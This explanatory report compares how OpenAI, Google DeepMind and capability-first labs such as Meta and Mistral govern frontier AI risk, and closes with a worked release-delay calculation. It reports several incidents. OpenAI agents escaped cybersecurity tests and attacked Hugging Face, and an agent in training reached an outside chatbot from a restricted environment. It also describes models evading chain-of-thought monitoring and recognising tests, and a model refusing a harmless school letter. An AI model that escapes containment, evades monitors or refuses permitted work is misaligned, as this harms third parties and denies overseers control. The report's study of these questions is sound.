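For a High model, OpenAI must have security controls in place during development. For biological and cyber capabilities, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. For High cyber capability, OpenAI must also protect against the model itself misbehaving before using it widely inside the company. A Critical model requires safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

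Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on the model at its most powerful settings, using a version that rarely refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities because better techniques may emerge later. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to misuse the model.

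A Safeguards Report then describes the ways severe harm could still occur, the evidence that each protection works, the remaining risk, and the report's own weaknesses. The group can recommend release, request more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. Under the framework, the group must reduce the risk while disrupting plans as little as it can. The framework also allows OpenAI, under certain conditions, to relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections.

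The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. The Future of Life Institute objects that executives can therefore override the Safety Advisory Group. The framework's wording supports this objection and also lets executives decide without the group's participation, because the group has no power to "filibuster". The executives appoint the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair.

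OpenAI's structure provides some checks on executives who override the advisory group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so an executive who ignored a warning would find it hard to hide that from staff. But these checks work only if someone uses them, and the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 gives directors a reason to hesitate. The advisory group is still useful even though it can't block a release, because its written recommendation makes an override deliberate and leaves a record of it, though the framework gives the public no right to see that record.

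There is also a dispute about the people who prepare the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson replied that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody disputes that different specialists are now responsible for different risks. This puts them closer to the engineers who build the models, but may make it harder for any one team to see how the risks combine.

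### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document to show how it complies with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The new document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers smaller disasters, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An accident that killed 60 people would qualify, but it would fall far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands. The new document also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which OpenAI had kept out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI says that it is still at an early stage in assessing manipulation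 and that monitoring after release may address the problem better than testing beforehand. This applies its argument for iterative deployment to a harm that usually builds up over time.

The fourth category, after cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation, is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI divides it into three tiers by how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive. A model at the second tier can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. The upper tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, so they add little new protection.

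The larger change is that OpenAI must explain, in a report that a regulator can use, why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what could invalidate that judgement. For its most capable models, it must consider every six months whether to update the report. It must publish material changes to the document, with reasons, within 30 days.

OpenAI designates this document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California law. The promise to halt development at Critical appears only in the Preparedness Framework, so it may be harder to enforce. The legal document also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only when a model might get around the company's oversight.

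### New rules for training and internal use

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from internal cybersecurity tests and attacked Hugging Face. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. It was not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin, citing a briefing by Pachocki, reports that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

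OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI insisted the tighter rules were not simply a reaction to the breach. The revision was still late by OpenAI's own standard. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it announced the rewrite eleven days after telling Axios that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its Astra model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

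OpenAI's practices have changed faster than its framework. Since August, the company has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at or above the level of one called Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is a significant sacrifice for a company short of chips.

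In late September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which sets out guidelines for training. Under these guidelines, a training team should explain in writing how it will contain and monitor the model and train it to behave well. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than that of an aircraft or a reactor.

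According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, a member of another team must then check the argument for flaws, assess the risk independently and write a dissent report. The training team must respond, and the case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. The board's safety committee should have access to the case, and auditors should have enough access to check it.

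Kroll and colleagues' warning about appointed critics applies here, but the duty to respond and the vetoes should make the dissent harder to ignore. Oddly, the vetoes let the head of safety stop a training run alone but don't let the whole Safety Advisory Group stop a release. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. It now trains frontier models without an internet connection, and a central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese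 news report.

Internal deployment begins when staff use the model for ordinary work outside that containment. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. It replays records of past coding work to see what the model would do in realistic situations. Staff have the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public. After external release, investigators look for misuse across many accounts, which can expose patterns no single conversation would show.

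An incident on September 20 tested part of this system. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot from an environment that should not have allowed it. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the run only after two and a half hours. If this was one of the most serious alerts, staff took far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August. An automatic pause for unacknowledged alerts would not have helped, because somebody had acknowledged this one. Being able to stop a run in 35 seconds also saves little time when people take hours to decide to do it. OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers.

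### Where learning from use fails

OpenAI can learn from a failure only if it notices it. Staff began to treat the July escape as a security incident on July 5, a day after an internal service that the agents were using became unstable and stopped. By then, the escape had already reached another company's systems. Misuse can be even harder to notice. A person who gets one useful step of a weapon design from a chatbot may do nothing suspicious for months, so a quiet period after release doesn't show that the model is safe.

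The people who benefit from these lessons are also different from those harmed along the way. OpenAI learned a great deal from the July incident, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) raised this problem of consent a year and a half earlier. It argued that a model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company during training or internal use without the public knowing, and that tests just before release would not catch this.

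OpenAI's own reasons for strict research controls support METR's argument. A model in training has not finished its safety training, and it may take huge numbers of actions without a person checking each one. Researchers may also run it on a much larger scale than any customer would, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The model may therefore be most dangerous before the first stage of public release. Staff can still learn from limited internal use, as the GitHub case showed, but only if the model stays contained while they do.

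Iterative deployment also needs time between the steps. OpenAI's example of Critical self-improvement is a new generation of models every four weeks, for several months. A lab might repair its safeguards in four weeks, but schools, courts and legislatures could hardly adapt in that time. The argument that gradual release lets society adapt therefore gets weaker as AI research speeds up, unless labs deliberately slow down.

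OpenAI has moved some way towards accepting this. In September it called for international agreement on when and how development should slow or stop. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it proposed on November 30 that developers should have to show adequate safeguards at each capability threshold before going further, starting with evidence that people can monitor the model. The most capable systems would then have to be shown to have adequate safeguards before they are used. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

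## Google DeepMind's position: scientific caution inside a large product company

DeepMind began in London in 2010 as a research laboratory, and its leaders still talk about AI as a science. They argue that a lab should understand a system through careful experiments before building a larger one. Since Google bought it in 2014, DeepMind has also based its case for being trustworthy on Google's money, security and pre-launch product reviews.

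### The argument for treating AI as a science

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, thinks of himself as a scientist first, according to the introduction to a published conversation between Hassabis and Manyika (2026). His best evidence for the scientific approach is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists had worked on that problem for fifty years, and AlphaFold won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind proved AlphaFold's accuracy in a blind competition, in which only the organisers had the answers. DeepMind also consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biology, security and ethics about how to release the results.

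Hassabis has often contrasted this method with Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things. In a January 2023 interview with *Time*, he compared some AI developers to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. When DeepMind added new risks to its safety framework in 2025, its executives called their approach "scientific and evidence-based" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

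The strongest argument for this philosophy is that scientists are supposed to predict what an experiment will do and stop to find out why when the prediction fails. A lab that did this with every model would notice a surprising ability before customers did. But AlphaFold was an unusually easy case because it did one thing and experimenters could measure whether it was right. There is no comparable set of correct answers for checking a general-purpose chatbot.

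This kind of caution also has a downside. In September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained to follow rules and cite evidence, but kept it as a research project. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later and became the company that most people associated with chatbots. Some of DeepMind's slowness came from a scientific misjudgement. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, notes that around 2019 the lab underestimated how much models would improve with scale alone, and fell behind for a while. Outsiders can't easily tell how often DeepMind held back because a system seemed dangerous and how often because its researchers found other ideas more interesting.

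Google's size is a more practical reason to expect caution. Google earns enough from advertising to pay for AI research without raising money from investors, so a delayed model doesn't threaten its survival. It has long experience of defending its systems against intruders, regularly tests them for weaknesses, and could lose billions of users if a product goes badly wrong. On the other hand, a large company's reviewers mostly know about harms that have happened before, such as privacy breaches and lawsuits. Google can also put a new model into search, phones and office software almost at once, which leaves less chance to learn from a small release. Its reviews haven't always produced timely evidence either. Fortune reported in 2025 that the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out weeks after the model.

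### How DeepMind tried to stay independent

DeepMind sold itself to Google partly because it was short of money. According to the *Book review*, by late 2012 the early investor Peter Thiel had declined to put in more. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked spending his time on fundraising and gave up a good deal of control to get back to research.

He and his co-founders asked for safeguards in return. Google agreed to ban military use of DeepMind's technology and to have an ethics board oversee it. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in the magazine *1843* that the founders had also secured a written agreement giving the board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. On paper this was stronger than any safeguard in the labs' current frameworks, because it took the most important decision away from the parent company's executives. But Google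 never published the board's membership, and outsiders never saw the board decide anything.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure. One of their ideas was a form of company that nonprofit groups use, because they believed no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to a separate structure, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that May. Google had little reason to agree, since it was paying for the research and would have given up control of the part most likely to be valuable.

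A reorganisation at Google had already ended one safeguard. DeepMind had appointed a panel of independent reviewers for its work with British hospitals, and some of them had criticised DeepMind in public. In 2018 Google decided to absorb the health team, and the panel ended because the unit it reviewed had moved, without anyone having to overrule the reviewers.

DeepMind lost its remaining distance from the rest of Google after ChatGPT's release. In TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), Mallaby recalls Hassabis's reaction to ChatGPT: "This is war. They've parked the tanks in my front yard." In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the merged lab. He organised the staff partly into "strike teams" and set them to work on Gemini.

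The merger gave Hassabis far more influence over Google's AI than he had before, but it also made caution more disruptive to Google's business. Before 2023, when DeepMind spent another six months on a system, this usually delayed a scientific paper. Afterwards, the same delay held up a product that much of the company depended on.

The military safeguard lasted until February 2025, when Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. On the same day, the lab published a stricter version of its policy on catastrophic risks.

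### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

That policy is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the lab first published in May 2024. The latest version (3.1, April 2026) is built around capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the lab works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and then identifies the minimum abilities the model would need. The levels cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and the automation of AI research.

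Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harms that are significant but less than severe. They apply to weapons, AI research and misalignment. One concerns stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to act unnoticed and to understand its own circumstances. A model that lacked both could not easily work against its developers for long.

DeepMind looks for these abilities with what it calls early-warning evaluations. It gives the model extra tools and computing power to approximate what other people might later build with it. Each critical level also has an alert threshold, which the model should hit before it reaches the level itself. If DeepMind tests in March and expects to test again in June, the March test has to trigger the alert for any level the model might reach by June. Ziosi and colleagues found that many developers' policies lack this kind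 of safety margin.

An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. But if DeepMind judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may move the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable when the original test was too easy. But a team under pressure would do the same with an inconvenient result, and under the framework Google itself judges which case applies.

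DeepMind does a full assessment of a new frontier model before first giving outsiders access. A later version needs another assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the original case for release. Google can skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the risk.

What happens next depends on the danger and on who will use the model:

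| Level the model has reached | To continue development | To use it inside Google | To release it outside Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No extra conditions | No extra conditions | No extra conditions |
| Misuse (weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation) | Adequate security for the weights | Adequate security | Adequate security and safeguards against misuse |
| Automated AI research, critical level | Adequate security | Adequate security, plus safeguards if the use is high-risk | Adequate security and safeguards |
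| AI research and misalignment, tracked level | Adequate security | Adequate security; for high-risk use, also safeguards or a judgement that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies | Adequate security, and either safeguards or the same judgement |

The rules for internal use make sense if the main worry is a criminal with an account, since Google's own engineers are unlikely to build a biological weapon. They are less suited to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which came from inside OpenAI and involved no malicious user. DeepMind's misalignment rules could catch a model capable of such an attack only if DeepMind's tests also showed the abilities or tendencies those rules cover. OpenAI's rules for High cyber capability are stricter on this point.

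For a model at a critical level, DeepMind also prepares a safety case, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release it. Below the thresholds the burden shifts, because Google considers a model acceptable if it has reached none of them. The quality of the early-warning tests is therefore very important, because if they miss a dangerous ability, DeepMind does not have to prepare a safety case or apply safeguards.

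The standard for "acceptable" is flexible too. When Google weighs the risk of misuse, it may consider whether rivals already offer similar models with few protections, in which case its own release would add little danger. It may also treat its security as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Anthropic and OpenAI have comparable provisions. Each is defensible for one company, but if all three base their security on one another's, they could settle on a level that none of them would have chosen alone. Google acknowledges the underlying problem, writing that some of its safeguards would protect society only if every relevant organisation provided similar protection.

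DeepMind reasons that it can assess automated AI research by its own rate of progress, alongside formal tests, because outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into speeding up AI research than it does. This measure avoids the artificiality of a benchmark, but only Google can see most of the evidence, and even insiders may interpret it late, as Anthropic did.

Google DeepMind (2025) presents the recent versions of its Frontier Safety Framework as a move towards broader assessments that end in an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, agrees that the latest version is an improvement, particularly in its tracked levels and higher security standard, but calls the new governance section thin and criticises how much still depends on Google's internal judgement. Google used the framework in its *Gemini 4 Argon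 Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers a model that the company at first withheld from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Who can stop a release

Several internal councils review this work. The February 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework gave three examples of bodies that might approve a response plan: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. At the time, Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who ran the lab's responsibility work, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. According to ConductAtlas' summary of the policy, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, Google cannot release a model broadly until a designated internal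 body has approved its safety case.

One advantage of this arrangement is that the people on the councils understand the technology and have enough seniority to get answers from engineers. Another is that, with several councils, the people proposing a doubtful release may have to convince others who did not work on the model. But the members are mostly executives of the company that wants to launch, and a list of bodies that might be involved doesn't show which one makes the final decision.

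The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which a panel of seven experts graded in July, found it "unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership" at Google DeepMind, and identified this as a central weakness. It recommended that the lab establish clear authority for decisions, appoint an executive risk officer and submit to an independent audit. The panel also criticised the lab for weakening its commitment to pause.

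Critics of OpenAI know that its executives make the final decision, but a council at Google may have an effective veto that the company hasn't described, or no veto at all. Google staff who want to stop a launch may not know whom they need to persuade. If a bad release went ahead, each council could reasonably believe that another had been responsible for it.

### The August 2026 reorganisation

The institute finished collecting its evidence in early June, before Google changed who ran the lab. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Hassabis announced the changes on August 5 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair of DeepMind, with fewer management duties. His deputy Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been chief technology officer and Google's chief AI architect, took over the division, including Gemini, as a senior vice president, according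 to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). Gemini's two original technical leads left to found a company together.

Google's main reason for the restructuring was competition. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, links it to delayed models and a string of senior departures. Seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development gave Reuters a similar account, which The Business Times published as *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). Gemini had briefly led the field in November 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook it. At a meeting with hundreds of staff in April, Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged DeepMind to move faster. By August, Google had postponed its new flagship Gemini model by two months because the model still lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding.

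Google held back an important model for two months because the model wasn't good enough to compete. An outsider who saw only the release date could easily have mistaken the delay for scientific caution.

The day after the announcement, staff learned at a meeting that some teams would leave DeepMind for other parts of Google, including a responsibility team of about 90 people. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that this team would join the global affairs division in early September, bringing it closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. The team assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to the Russian news report *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026).

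Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting dangers in new models, including cybersecurity threats. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds a concern about access, which may be the most serious of these fears. Testers need early versions of a model and frank conversations with the engineers who trained it, and both are easier to get from colleagues than from another division.

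There is also a reasonable case for moving risk assessors out of a lab. While the team belonged to DeepMind, it reported ultimately to the executive who had to deliver Gemini. Banks and airlines often separate the people who check risks from the people who run the business to avoid this kind of conflict. But the move makes the team more independent only if its new managers want to hear bad news. Those managers, in global affairs, have to defend Google before governments, and a finding that Gemini could help someone build a weapon would make that job harder. A risk officer with direct access to the board, or an outside auditor, would have avoided both the pressure to launch a product and the pressure to protect the company's position.

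The effect of the move will depend on details such as whether the team keeps its right to see unreleased models and whether it can raise an objection with the councils without its new managers' approval.

### Trust and governance

Hassabis chose to rely on personal influence. In Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner quotes what Hassabis told his biographer. Hassabis had first wanted a "trustless" guarantee of safety, one that would not depend on anybody's good intentions. He later decided to focus on building "real trust", so that he would be included in the discussion when a safety question came up.

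After the ethics board and the talks on independence failed, this was a sensible choice. Google could ignore a contract if nobody outside could see whether it was enforced, but would find it harder to ignore the scientist running its most important research. Someone who understands a model can also respond to a danger that no contract anticipated.

In June 2026 the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch argued that trust cannot replace governance. Much in DeepMind's history supports that argument. Trust in a leader doesn't pass automatically to a successor, and employees who rely on it have nothing to appeal to when the leader disagrees with them or loses an argument with superiors. Within two months of Kirsch's argument, Hassabis had moved to a less powerful position. Kavukcuoglu may be just as careful, but the staff and the public have to judge that afresh.

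In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes writing a 25-page proposal for overseeing military use of the company's AI, which experts in military and surveillance law praised. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Managers had assured Turner that Google wouldn't sign a deal with the US military, but it signed one while his proposal was still pending. Turner writes that the contract contained no effective restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and he resigned over it.

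This is one side of the dispute, and a military contract differs from the release of a dangerous model. Hassabis may also have argued against the terms in private and lost. Whether he did makes little difference to the question of governance, because Turner had taken his objection to the most sympathetic powerful person in the company, and no procedure obliged anyone to answer it before Google signed. Mowshowitz, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, calls the episode a cautionary tale because Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google on the condition that nothing like it would happen.

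Formal rules alone would not have been enough. The ethics board was one, and it failed because Google controlled whether it did anything. Since 2014, DeepMind has lacked a body that can enforce a safeguard against Google's wishes. Hassabis now seems to want something similar for the whole industry. In 2026 he called for a standards body within the US government to oversee frontier labs, modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Such a body could hold Google to a commitment no matter who was running DeepMind.

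## The case for putting capability first

Hardly any lab calls itself capability-first, so the best case for this approach comes from people who defend parts of it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the fullest version in his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French lab Mistral, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also oppose an industry slowdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated when speed would be worth the danger. Elon Musk is harder to place because critics consider his lab, xAI, one of the least careful, but in September he backed a call to slow down by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026).

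### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that AI far beyond human ability could cure most of what kills them, including ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The surgery might be fatal, but so might waiting, so the patient has to weigh both risks.

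At that rate, a month's delay would mean about five million more deaths, but only if it postponed the cures by a month. Holding back a coding assistant while testers finish probably wouldn't delay them that long, especially if the lab's own researchers went on using it. The argument is much stronger against a long halt to research than against a short delay before release. Bostrom himself finds that under many assumptions the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

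Zuckerberg worries more about foreign competition. He thinks a two-month lead is extremely valuable and that slowing American releases by even a month could let foreign models pull ahead, though he accepts that a lab with a longer lead might use the time to make its model safer. There is also a lot of money at stake, since roughly 40% of the stock market depends on optimism about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A fall in share prices would hurt many people, but that is a different kind of loss from a patient going without a treatment.

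### Whether better models are safer

Meta used to teach its models to handle dangerous requests one scenario at a time. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that because Meta's newer model, Muse Spark, can reason, the company trained it on the reasons behind the safety rules as well as the rules themselves. Meta expects such a model to handle unanticipated situations better, and its protections to improve as its reasoning does. xAI (2026) goes further in its current framework, claiming that its models tend to refuse malicious requests even without safety-specific training data.

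Zuckerberg also thinks the market rewards safety, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. Huang calls speed versus safety a "false choice", although he agrees that a company should pause when it notices a product is unsafe. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports both views in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

Advocates of putting capability first are right about many ordinary failures. An agent that deletes the wrong files because it misunderstood an instruction is both dangerous and useless, and a more capable model may fix both problems. But a model that understands a rule may still not follow it. The OpenAI model that posted its results on GitHub got past restrictions that had stopped weaker models. Meta's own *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists the ability to recognise a test and change behaviour in response among the abilities that could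 lead to a loss of control, and that ability is also likely to grow as models improve. Customer demand is also a limited safeguard, because a fraudster would be satisfied with an agent that obediently helps to defraud someone else.

### Strong tools for defenders

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent hacking tool, that person could break into almost any system. If everyone had it, he says, people would use it to find and repair their own weaknesses, and computers would become more secure than they are today. He points out that Hugging Face relied on open models, whose weights anyone can download, to patch vulnerabilities during its security incident. Restricting such models could leave many small organisations without a good defence, because no lab selects them as trusted partners.

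Mensch adds that withholding one model achieves little when others can do the same work. He told a French commission of inquiry that Mistral's models or Chinese ones could find the same flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, offers some support by citing a gap of only 3.3% between the best closed and open models on a popular leaderboard, though a small gap in general performance doesn't prove equal skill at hacking. CEPS also takes the gap as a warning that once open models catch up, people can run them without guardrails.

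The argument for defenders depends on whether they can act first. They have to find a flaw, write a fix and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine they missed. This is a reason to give defenders a head start. Zuckerberg proposes something close to that, with labs sharing unfinished models with the government and providing engineers to help it secure critical systems before release.

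Biological threats are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. Zuckerberg admits that there are few precedents for judging this risk. He would control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and change strategy if examples of harm began to appear, but the first example could be a pandemic.

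### Who may withhold a technology

Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading labs keep their powerful models for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound, because no other system could then check theirs. He also objects to labs imposing their values on users, and gives the example of a model that refused to help write a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that Mistral and other European companies accuse American rivals of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance.

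A lab may also be guessing at the risks when it decides to withhold a model. In its framework, xAI calls exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". A private company that denies people a useful tool because of such a scenario exercises a power that no voter gave it, and may keep using the tool itself.

But voters didn't give Meta the power to expose people to a risk either. Publishing a model's weights is also one company's decision, and no later government can fully reverse it. The lack of a mandate from voters is therefore a better argument for involving public authorities than for releasing by default. Zuckerberg accepts part of this point. He says Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This would limit his discretion, but company directors are not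 a public authority.

### The delay inequality

These arguments imply a rule: delay a release only if the expected harm avoided is greater than the benefit lost. In symbols, delay only if

$$(p_{\text{now}} - p_{\text{later}}) \times H > B$$

where $p_{\text{now}}$ is the probability of a serious harm if the lab releases today, $p_{\text{later}}$ is the probability after the delay, $H$ is the size of the harm, and $B$ is what society loses by waiting.

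Suppose an invented lab, Cedar, is considering a three-month delay that would cost the public $300 million in benefits. The main danger is a wave of automated fraud costing $2 billion, and three more months of work would cut its probability from 10% to 4%. In millions of dollars,

$$(0.10 - 0.04) \times 2000 = 120 < 300$$

so Cedar should release. The answer changes with the kind of harm:

| Case | Fall in probability | Harm counted | Expected harm avoided | Rule's answer |
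|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, and Cedar can withdraw the model | 6 points | $2 billion | $120 million | Release |
| Fraud, and Cedar has published the weights | 6 points | $10 billion | $600 million | Delay |
| Published weights, but Cedar ignores harm to non-users | 6 points | $1 billion | $60 million | Release |
| Pandemic | 0.05 points | $2 trillion | $1 billion | Delay |

In the second case, the fraud lasts longer because Cedar can't take the model back. Irreversibility also makes waiting more valuable, which the simple inequality leaves out, because Cedar can still release later if new evidence is reassuring but can't undo a release if the evidence is bad.

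The third case assumes that nine-tenths of the victims never used the product. If Cedar considers only its customers, it releases a model that does more harm than good. Zuckerberg argues that labs already face "significant liability" for harm (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Liability helps when victims can trace the damage to a company that can pay for it. It would help much less after a pandemic that cost $2 trillion, which is more than Anthropic is worth. Even if Cedar counted everyone, some people would reject the calculation because it lets benefits to users outweigh injuries to people who never agreed to the risk.

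In the pandemic case, the rule favours delay if waiting lowers the probability by more than 0.015 percentage points, and release if the reduction is smaller. Nobody knows the actual reduction, and no trial could measure a difference that small, so for the worst dangers the answer still depends on who bears the burden of proof.

Competition affects both sides of the inequality. If a rival already sells an equally capable model, Cedar's delay prevents little harm, as Mensch says of Mythos. But the public also loses little by waiting, because people can use the rival's model. Cedar mainly loses revenue, which doesn't belong in $B$.

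Bostrom applies similar reasoning to the largest possible harm. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it carries a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

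The first result is odd because it relies on an average. At a risk of 96%, expected life is still 56 years, but almost nobody would accept the gamble. Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for extra years being worth less to someone who already has many, and he still finds that high risks are often worth accepting. The simple version also compares launching now with never launching. When he lets the date vary, the best choice is often a moderate delay, typically of less than ten years, or a longer one if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. If safety work achieves almost nothing, waiting usually makes little sense, unless the risk is so extreme that never launching is the best choice in the model.

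Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today, so it gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent", although at 58 he is one of the people it is supposed to benefit. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom told another critic that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only people alive today, but thought that perspective worth examining as one part of a fuller view.

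### Meta, xAI and Mistral in practice

Meta has been more cautious about releasing models than its chief executive's essay suggests. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company might need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. Meta resumed open releases in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Meta also held back its Muse agent for several months over safety and security. Zuckerberg cites this delay as proof that a lab can slow down without waiting for its rivals.

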